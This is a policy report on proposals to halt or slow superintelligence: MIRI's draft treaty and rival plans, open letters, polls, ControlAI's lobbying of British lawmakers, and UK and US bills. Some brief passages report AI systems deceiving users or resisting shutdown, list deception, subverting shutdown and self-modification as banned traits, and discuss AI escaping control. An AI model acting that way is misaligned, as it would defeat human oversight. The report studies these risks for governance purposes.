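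### Outsiders and countries that leave

Article I reserves for members any AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members would not have to act against it, but they could not obstruct other members' reasonable measures, which could include Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once the United States and China do. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure, and holdouts could face sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but three states that never joined, India, Pakistan and Israel, acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one state developing superintelligence outside the agreement would be too many. Their proposal raises a problem of consent, because a non-member could lose access to chips, and even be attacked,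 under rules it never accepted.

The agreement has no expiry date. Article XV lets a member leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or let officials permanently disable them. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. These rules are meant to stop a country from building up its chips as a member and then leaving with everything it needs to race toward superintelligence.

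If an American government decided to leave, it would have little reason to surrender its data centres first, and China could hardly force it to. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that the draft does not include. Each country could install kill switches in the other's clusters, chips could stop working unless several countries renewed their licences, or important data centres could be located in third countries able to seize them.

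### One laboratory, or no treaty

Some proposals would let some AI development continue during a halt. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would prohibit such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's work. The exemption would give governments something in return for accepting a cap on their own companies. MAGIC resembles GUARD, the joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path*. The three did not work out whether states would agree to the ban or how they would enforce it.

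Scher and colleagues doubt that an international body would know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do. A consortium would end the race, but it could still build a system that nobody could control. A single laboratory would also give enormous power to whoever governed it. Scher and colleagues would allow a globally monitored project only as part of ending a halt, once alignment research had matured.

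*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats instead of a treaty. Its approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project through cyberattacks or possibly strikes on data centres. This threat is meant to deter states from trying, and it doesn't require inspectors in data centres.

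But without agreed limits, each government must decide for itself what counts as an aggressive bid, and it might mistake an ordinary expansion for one. MIRI's Article XII allows similar attacks but ties them to published thresholds. Deterrence also works only if rivals can detect and reach a project. It restrains a state that tries to pull far ahead, but several states could still advance together. That may satisfy someone who mainly fears one country's dominance, but not someone who thinks any superintelligence would escape control.

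### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

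World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first.

These conditions are in the commentary, not in the treaty's fifteen articles. The draft also doesn't define how much agreement among researchers is enough, or whose agreement counts. Ending the halt would presumably take an amendment, so either council member could prolong it indefinitely. The objection that MIRI has no exit plan is largely right, because MIRI has goals for the end of a halt but no procedure for deciding whether they have been met. Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate. A precise test would be hard to write before the science exists, but an agreement could at least name the people who would apply it.

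A halt may also be hard to end because the evidence that alignment methods work would come mainly from systems much weaker than superintelligence. The technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, which would make the evidence more relevant. But the closer those models came to superintelligence, the more they would risk causing the harm that the halt was meant to prevent.

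The agreement might also fail before anyone met the conditions. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the halt to hold and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

### The slower path in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, allows development to continue slowly. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not intervened. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, and call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project.

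In AI 2040 Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. According to an unofficial guide, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries declare their computing infrastructure and all new training stops for a time. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. If a government objects to something it sees, the governments discuss it and may agree to ban it. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". The weights stay private because a secret project could build on them and anyone who has them can easily remove a model's safeguards.

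| | MIRI's draft | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Capped until the halt ends | Stops briefly, then grows in steps |
| Research into better methods | Prohibited or controlled | Public |
| Who can work at the frontier | Nobody | Dozens of companies in several countries |
| Superintelligence | After the exit conditions are met | In 2040 |
| If the deal breaks down | A departing country gives up its chips over a year | Each side's chips are destroyed |

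Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the destruction of chips "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Under the deal, China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the other country's forces could quickly reach them. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before those forces arrived. Chinese forces would likewise move to seize the American sites in Mongolia, and the United States would destroy its chips first. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American chips would also need encrypted messages from China to keep running.

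Because the plan lets countries accumulate far more computing power during the slowdown, it depends heavily on this threat. If the deal ended and the chips survived, developers could use them to reach superintelligence very quickly. Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder" and says the danger depends on what would have happened without the plan. If extinction were already 99% likely, a faster race could hardly make matters worse. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented a runaway, the extra chips could make things much worse.

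MIRI's draft has a smaller version of the same problem, since it would keep existing chips running so that people could go on using today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might break out of the agreement quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call an open-ended halt Plan S. They think even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race, perhaps in worse political conditions. Under their own plan, researchers would by then have had better AI systems to study and use for alignment work. They are sympathetic to a version of Plan S that stops development for several years and then resumes it under an agreed plan, which would provide a way to end the halt that MIRI's draft lacks. They say the choice depends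 on how stable a deal would be and on whether more capable AI would help safety research more than it added to the danger.

If a deal were likely to collapse, there would be a strong case for using the time before then to make progress, but the managed slowdown in AI 2040 requires more of governments than a halt does. Under a halt, officials have to hold a fixed limit, whereas under a managed slowdown they have to judge repeatedly whether the next models are safe. The scenario assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of itself and the world, while the Chinese government behaves as it would in reality. The plan would be hard to carry out because it works only if the American government is exceptionally wise.

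### Surveillance, lost benefits and secret projects

An authoritarian government could abuse the chip registers and research monitoring that a halt requires. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more dangerous. They think a private company will probably build superintelligence, and that if the system stayed under control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, and suggest limiting any new powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries.

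This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. The draft also does little for individuals. Only member states can bring a complaint under Article XI, so a scientist whose work the technical body had banned would have to rely on domestic courts, which offer little protection in an authoritarian state. Kokotajlo and his co-authors share the worry about a tiny group controlling superintelligence, which is one reason they want many companies at the frontier, but that safeguard requires letting the frontier advance.

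One benefit lost in a halt would be AI that might protect people from other AI systems. A stronger model could find and repair software flaws before criminals exploited them. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get powerful tools first. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but they don't rule out exemptions for defensive work.

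AI 2040 would give up much less. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. These figures are forecasts within a scenario, but they show that its slowdown would still bring enormous upheaval.

A long halt also gives a secret project more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls control over new chips "easy", because the few companies that design and make them are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Chips already sold are harder to find. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that a secret project in their scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success, because it would have to both stay hidden and move fast enough. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project blog that a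 government might run such a project even if it expected it to fail, because the deal would meanwhile slow its rival.

The estimate doesn't apply to MIRI's halt, because in AI 2040 a secret project has to catch up with legal companies that keep advancing. Under a halt, legal AI would barely advance, so a small group could eventually overtake it. But the group would have fewer published ideas to use, because the research restrictions would apply to everyone else. If it succeeded, other countries might have very little time to respond. In the AI 2040 forecast for an unrestricted race, only two months separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence.

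### From hotlines to binding limits

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They describe six stages as one hypothetical path.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would make their joint promise about cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. The promise would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that limits AI control over nuclear weapons. Both governments would also publish limited information about the chips and AI research they track, and fund work on verification.

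The second stage adds hotlines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other the purpose, capabilities and hardware of its most consequential AI systems, and the location and capacity of its data centres. It does not have to share weights or algorithms. Other countries can begin disclosing voluntarily in the same format.

These steps require fairly few resources and would be useful even if no treaty followed. The second stage also includes prior notice of large training runs and deployments, which could keep a rival from reading a sudden advance as preparation for an attack.

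In the third stage, the United States and China negotiate binding limits (the training cap, the rules for chips and the research restrictions) and test ways to check how chips are used. This is a much bigger step, because governments would have to give up work they had previously only disclosed. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, countries work on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would bring. They build superintelligence in the sixth, once they have solutions.

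Scher and colleagues give no dates. The START I talks lasted nine years, with interruptions. If AI negotiations took as long and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, that requirement would have fallen almost 20,000-fold by the time the limits began. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could lead to much faster action. Governments that had already counted their chips and tested inspections would then be better able to agree on limits they could enforce.

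## How open letters and polls gathered public support

Since 2023, campaigners have used open letters to show public support, which MIRI thinks could speed up an agreement. They can now also cite a series of polls. Large numbers of people have signed the letters or expressed support in the polls, but few of them have endorsed a treaty, and none of the five main letters asks for a compute cap.

### The letters of 2023

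The Future of Life Institute's pause letter came out in March 2023 and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It called for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory announced one.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred researchers and executives signed at the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement requested no particular action. It was compatible with a halt, licensing, or more safety research inside the companies, so an executive could sign it and keep training larger models.

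### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* is brief, like the extinction statement, but it also makes a concrete demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

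The signatories disagree on much else. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Pope's AI advisor Paolo Benanti, and the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. The institute's newsletter adds seven former members of Congress from both parties, business leaders such as Richard Branson, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

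That newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The statement's page has shown 71,390, of which 5,000 came from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest figure, 134,015, appears in the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters. It is probably the most recent of the three, because the list also includes a declaration from March 2026. The institute checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. It confirms some signatures directly with the signatory or through a public declaration.

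### Why so many different people could sign

The statement does not specify a compute threshold, who would enforce the prohibition, or what it would cost. Its short preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction. A signatory needs to share only one of them, so someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who fears a rogue machine can support the same prohibition.

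The two conditions for lifting the prohibition widen the coalition further. An engineer who expects researchers to solve alignment can sign and treat the prohibition as temporary. A religious leader who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence can also sign, expecting that the public will never consent. The scientific condition appeals to people who worry mainly about control, and public buy-in appeals to those who object to a few companies deciding for everyone. The conditions also explain how Russell could say the statement was not a ban in the usual sense while another signatory called it an unequivocal one.

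The statement's page describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas the press release said "most". A system could meet the press release's description years before it met the page's. The difference hardly matters for an appeal, but in a treaty it could determine whether a company's next model was legal.

MIRI's draft has to settle such questions, and its fifteen articles give nearly every part of this coalition a reason to leave. An American nationalist might refuse to let Chinese inspectors approve training runs in Texas. A retired military officer might object to a clause permitting strikes on data centres. The laboratory researchers who signed would have to accept a cap far below the compute used to train the models they work on, and limits on what they may study. Signatories may well accept some of these measures,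 but a negotiator can't tell from their signatures which ones.

An appeal can be useful even if it is vague. The institute says the statement is meant to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A politician who privately shares that view may be more willing to voice it after seeing an admiral, a duchess and a Nobel laureate do so. The campaign against nuclear weapons also won a mandate to negotiate in 2016, before delegates had agreed on a text. But that mandate came from governments, which then had to work out the details.

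### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, is closer to a demand for a treaty. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers say a future treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee it.

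The organisers deliberately keep the list small by accepting signatures only from people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". More than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations have signed, up from about 200 and 50 at the launch. They include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Notable Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed.

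The call leaves scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. Two of the organisers' examples resemble ControlAI's prohibitions: no AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and no AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Other examples concern how people use AI, including for mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the sexual exploitation of children. Governments could therefore adopt several red lines without restricting the development of superintelligence.

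In the first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from over twenty. By their account, participants at every workshop independently arrived at the same six areas of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

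The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on red lines, and they agreed only on which subjects the lines should cover. They would still have to agree on where to draw each line, a problem that *A Narrow Path* has also faced with loss of control.

The deadline was always ambitious, and the organisers' own suggested timetable would not have met it. They hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva would produce a clearer set in July. They then hoped that, by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Talks would therefore have begun around the deadline for an agreement. The nuclear ban, which moved quickly, took just over eight months from a committee vote on negotiations to an adopted text.

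Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026. On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if they do, the framework will arrive almost a year late and might not prohibit anything.

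### The employees' letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published the newest of the five letters, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for steering the pace of automated AI development.

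The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had also signed. In the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi called it the most important open letter in years and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

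These signatures are fewer than those on the Superintelligence Statement but in some ways more informative, because the signatories know the technology first-hand and many would lose money or interesting work if development slowed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the top companies had about 5,000 technical staff. The companies have grown since, and some signatories may not be technical, but they are clearly more than a handful of dissenters.

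It asks for much less than a halt, though. A government could meet the whole request by funding research on chip monitoring and starting talks about it, which is roughly what MIRI proposes for the first stage of its path. The government would not have to promise to use the tools. People who want superintelligence soon but would like a working way to stop its development could sign, as could people who hope the tools will lead to a prohibition.

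| Letter | Date | Does it demand a treaty? | Does it demand a prohibition? | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | No | No, a pause of at least six months | Over 30,000 |
| Extinction-risk statement | May 2023 | No | No | Several hundred at launch |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Yes, an enforceable international agreement | Yes, of uses and behaviours still to be chosen | Over 300 people and 90 organisations |
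| Superintelligence Statement | October 2025 | No | Yes, of developing superintelligence | 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | No, an international effort to build tools | No | 1,324 |

Adding up the last column would make little sense because the letters have different kinds of signers. Anyone can sign the Superintelligence Statement, while signers of the Global Call were selected for prominence and signers of the employees' letter by employer. Some people, like Pachocki, also signed more than one letter, so a total would count them more than once.

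### How worried the public is

People choose whether to sign open letters, so polls are a better guide to the wider public. Most recent polls come from the United States, and they show that Americans are uneasy about AI. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults chose "too quickly" in February 2026 and 2% chose "too slowly". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

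The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Only 38% were very concerned. A person who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so the 73% may include people who think disaster is unlikely.

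A survey that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Superintelligence Statement used a higher probability threshold, with "likely" meaning a chance of 61% or more. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. But significant harm covers far more than extinction, and the figure applies only to AI developed without those safeguards.

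Many people also worry more about misuse of AI than about the dangers that motivate a halt. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. MIRI's argument depends mostly on the second danger. Safeguards against misuse, such as checks on customers, could satisfy many of those worried about the first while development continued.

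### From concern to a ban

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives in the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices on 10 and 11 June 2026. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The margin of error was 4.2 points, much too small to explain the difference between the two results.

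In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, drawing on a poll from earlier that month, also reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

In the survey that found the highest support for a stop, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters of the same sample also supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. They may have seen the two policies as much the same, but a treaty drafter has to choose between them.

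| Poll | Choice that stops development | Alternative | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause until safety is proven | None, respondents could also support slow development | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban | No rules | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
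| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful systems | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Most Americans would prefer a ban to no rules, but most would also prefer licensing to a ban, so advocates of a halt and advocates of licensing can each fairly cite a majority. The Superintelligence Statement falls somewhere between the policies in this table because it would stop only one kind of AI. Transformer reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

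Pollsters have seldom asked about treaties. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in August that majorities in both parties favored an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. People can picture a weapon that kills without human control and may expect a ban to have little effect on their own lives. A limit on training compute is harder to picture, and it would affect products they use.

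### Costs and votes

A few poll questions do mention a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

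These polls are evidence against the idea that voters would punish any politician who let the AI race slow down. But people who already think AI is moving too fast would give up little by accepting slower progress. The questions do not mention foreign inspectors in American data centres, limits on what scientists may publish, or a decades-long freeze on better medical and programming tools. Support might hold up once opponents publicized these drawbacks, but polls like these can't establish that it would.

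People also disagree about who should be in charge. Fox News respondents split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were among the public's top choices to decide how advanced AI develops. This result is encouraging for a treaty, although MIRI's draft would leave the final decisions to two governments. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which makes the support for the industry in the Fox News poll more surprising.

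None of these questions asked people to weigh AI against prices, health care or the other issues that usually decide elections, so a majority may worry about AI and still vote on something else. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue, but this had not yet given the Democrats a clear lead on it.

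AI entered the 2026 midterm campaign through data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders say became prominent in major races. The AI Policy Institute found 57% support for banning a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules. Data centres are visible to voters, and a candidate can promise to block one. Jobs are a similarly immediate concern. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving lorries. Voters like him might support a halt on superintelligence, but a law that protected their jobs might satisfy them just as well.

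## How campaigners recruit lawmakers and measure progress

People who think AI is moving too fast have no direct say in a treaty, so campaigners also need allies in legislatures. ControlAI's staff first contact lawmakers without an introduction, then brief those who agree to meet and ask them to sign a public statement. They then encourage supportive lawmakers to raise the issue in debates and questions, and finally offer them a bill to introduce. This method has progressed furthest in Britain.

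### From cold contact to a signature

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that ControlAI started without any contacts in Parliament. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, its staff approached every lawmaker, and many of those they met had never heard of the risks of superintelligence. British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff and must follow many subjects, so they seldom have time for technical papers. ControlAI also gives the public an online tool for emailing their MPs, which García Martínez believes made MPs more willing to engage.

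Two ControlAI staff attend most briefings. They explain, for example, that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. This surprises many parliamentarians. One of them stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what a single lawmaker could do, and she now brings up next steps much earlier. ControlAI first asks lawmakers to sign its campaign statement.

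Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, of which 140 were first briefings. She gave 126 of these to parliamentarians in person and the other 14 only to their staff. MPs accounted for 42% of the first briefings (about 59 MPs, or one in eleven members of the House of Commons), members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

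By the end of that period, over 100 parliamentarians had signed. If all of them had been briefed themselves, that would be about four in five of the lawmakers briefed. The true share may be lower, since some could have signed through colleagues without a briefing. Lawmakers who agree to discuss human extinction with a stranger are also probably more sympathetic than other members, so ControlAI couldn't expect the same success with all of them.

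Staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest, because early supporters took a bigger risk with their reputations. The next 30 or 40 came steadily as the briefings continued. After that, García Martínez writes, supporters introduced their colleagues and each new signature took less effort.

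She describes the campaign as spreading faster and faster, but later counts don't clearly show this. The impact report gives over 110 supporters after one year, and Fortune (2026) gives more than 125 at the end of July 2026. These are rounded minimums, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the coalition seems to have grown more slowly in 2026 than in its first year. ControlAI may have shifted its focus to legislation and other countries. In June 2026 it launched a Canadian campaign with over 30 lawmakers.

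### What the British lawmakers endorsed

The statement begins by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and growth, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the British government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

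Signing it therefore doesn't commit a lawmaker to a ban, a compute cap or a treaty. Both supporters of licensing and supporters of a halt could sign. The signatories listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Des Browne, who has separately argued for banning superintelligence.

García Martínez says openly that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that ControlAI then began to discuss prohibition with lawmakers who understood the issue better. She also advises campaigners never to change their message to suit a listener. Starting with a mild request is compatible with that advice as long as ControlAI doesn't present the 125 signatures as support for a ban.

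A letter from September 2026 is better evidence of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is a little over half the number who had endorsed the statement, though the two groups may not fully overlap.

### The British bill

In December 2025, supporters began using parliamentary debates and committee questions to call for a prohibition. The Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one specifically on an international moratorium. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits ControlAI with spearheading both debates and a cross-party amendment to a government bill that March.

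ControlAI worked with parliamentary lawyers to draft its own bill, presented it to the prime minister's office and invited MPs to introduce it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which was before Parliament by mid-September 2026.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a bill that would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition doesn't mention intelligence. It is closer to the If Anyone Builds It draft's test of whether an AI could destroy humanity, but the threshold is lower because the system would only need to be able to defeat the authorities of one country.

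The bill would also impose monitoring and restrict precursors to superintelligence. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The government would have to seek an international agreement to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence worldwide.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning a backbench MP, not the government, introduced it. Such bills rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and most lack government support. Burnham's government has already said that the bill is not the right approach.

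### The Sanders–Casar bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government.

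The first test may have changed before the sponsors introduced the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". With the word "match", the ban would also cover AGI, and a company might have to argue that its existing models weren't yet as good as people at a broad range of tasks.

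A second prohibition applies to systems that fall short of superintelligence. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, and a company couldn't use such a system internally either. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

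- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, lists this among the abilities the bill would ban.

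The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

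People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls a "corporate death penalty".

Like Sobel's bill, this one has an international clause, which would commit the United States to pursuing agreements against superintelligence, coordinating with allies and using tools such as export controls. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on other countries acting, and some in the technology industry have objected to that.

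| | Sobel's bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test for superintelligence | Can defeat British authorities and so seriously damage national security | Exceeds human cognitive ability, or could disempower humanity |
| Less capable systems | Monitoring and restrictions on precursors | Ban on any system with a listed trait, and a temporary pause on advanced AI |
| Penalties | Large fines or prison | Up to 20 years in prison, "corporate death penalty" |
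| International duty | Seek a global ban | Seek agreements to ban superintelligence |
| Position in December 2026 | Introduced, opposed by the government | Introduced, not passed |

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Opponents include the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Its statement *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) argues that a ban would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices.

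Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. If the bill hasn't passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

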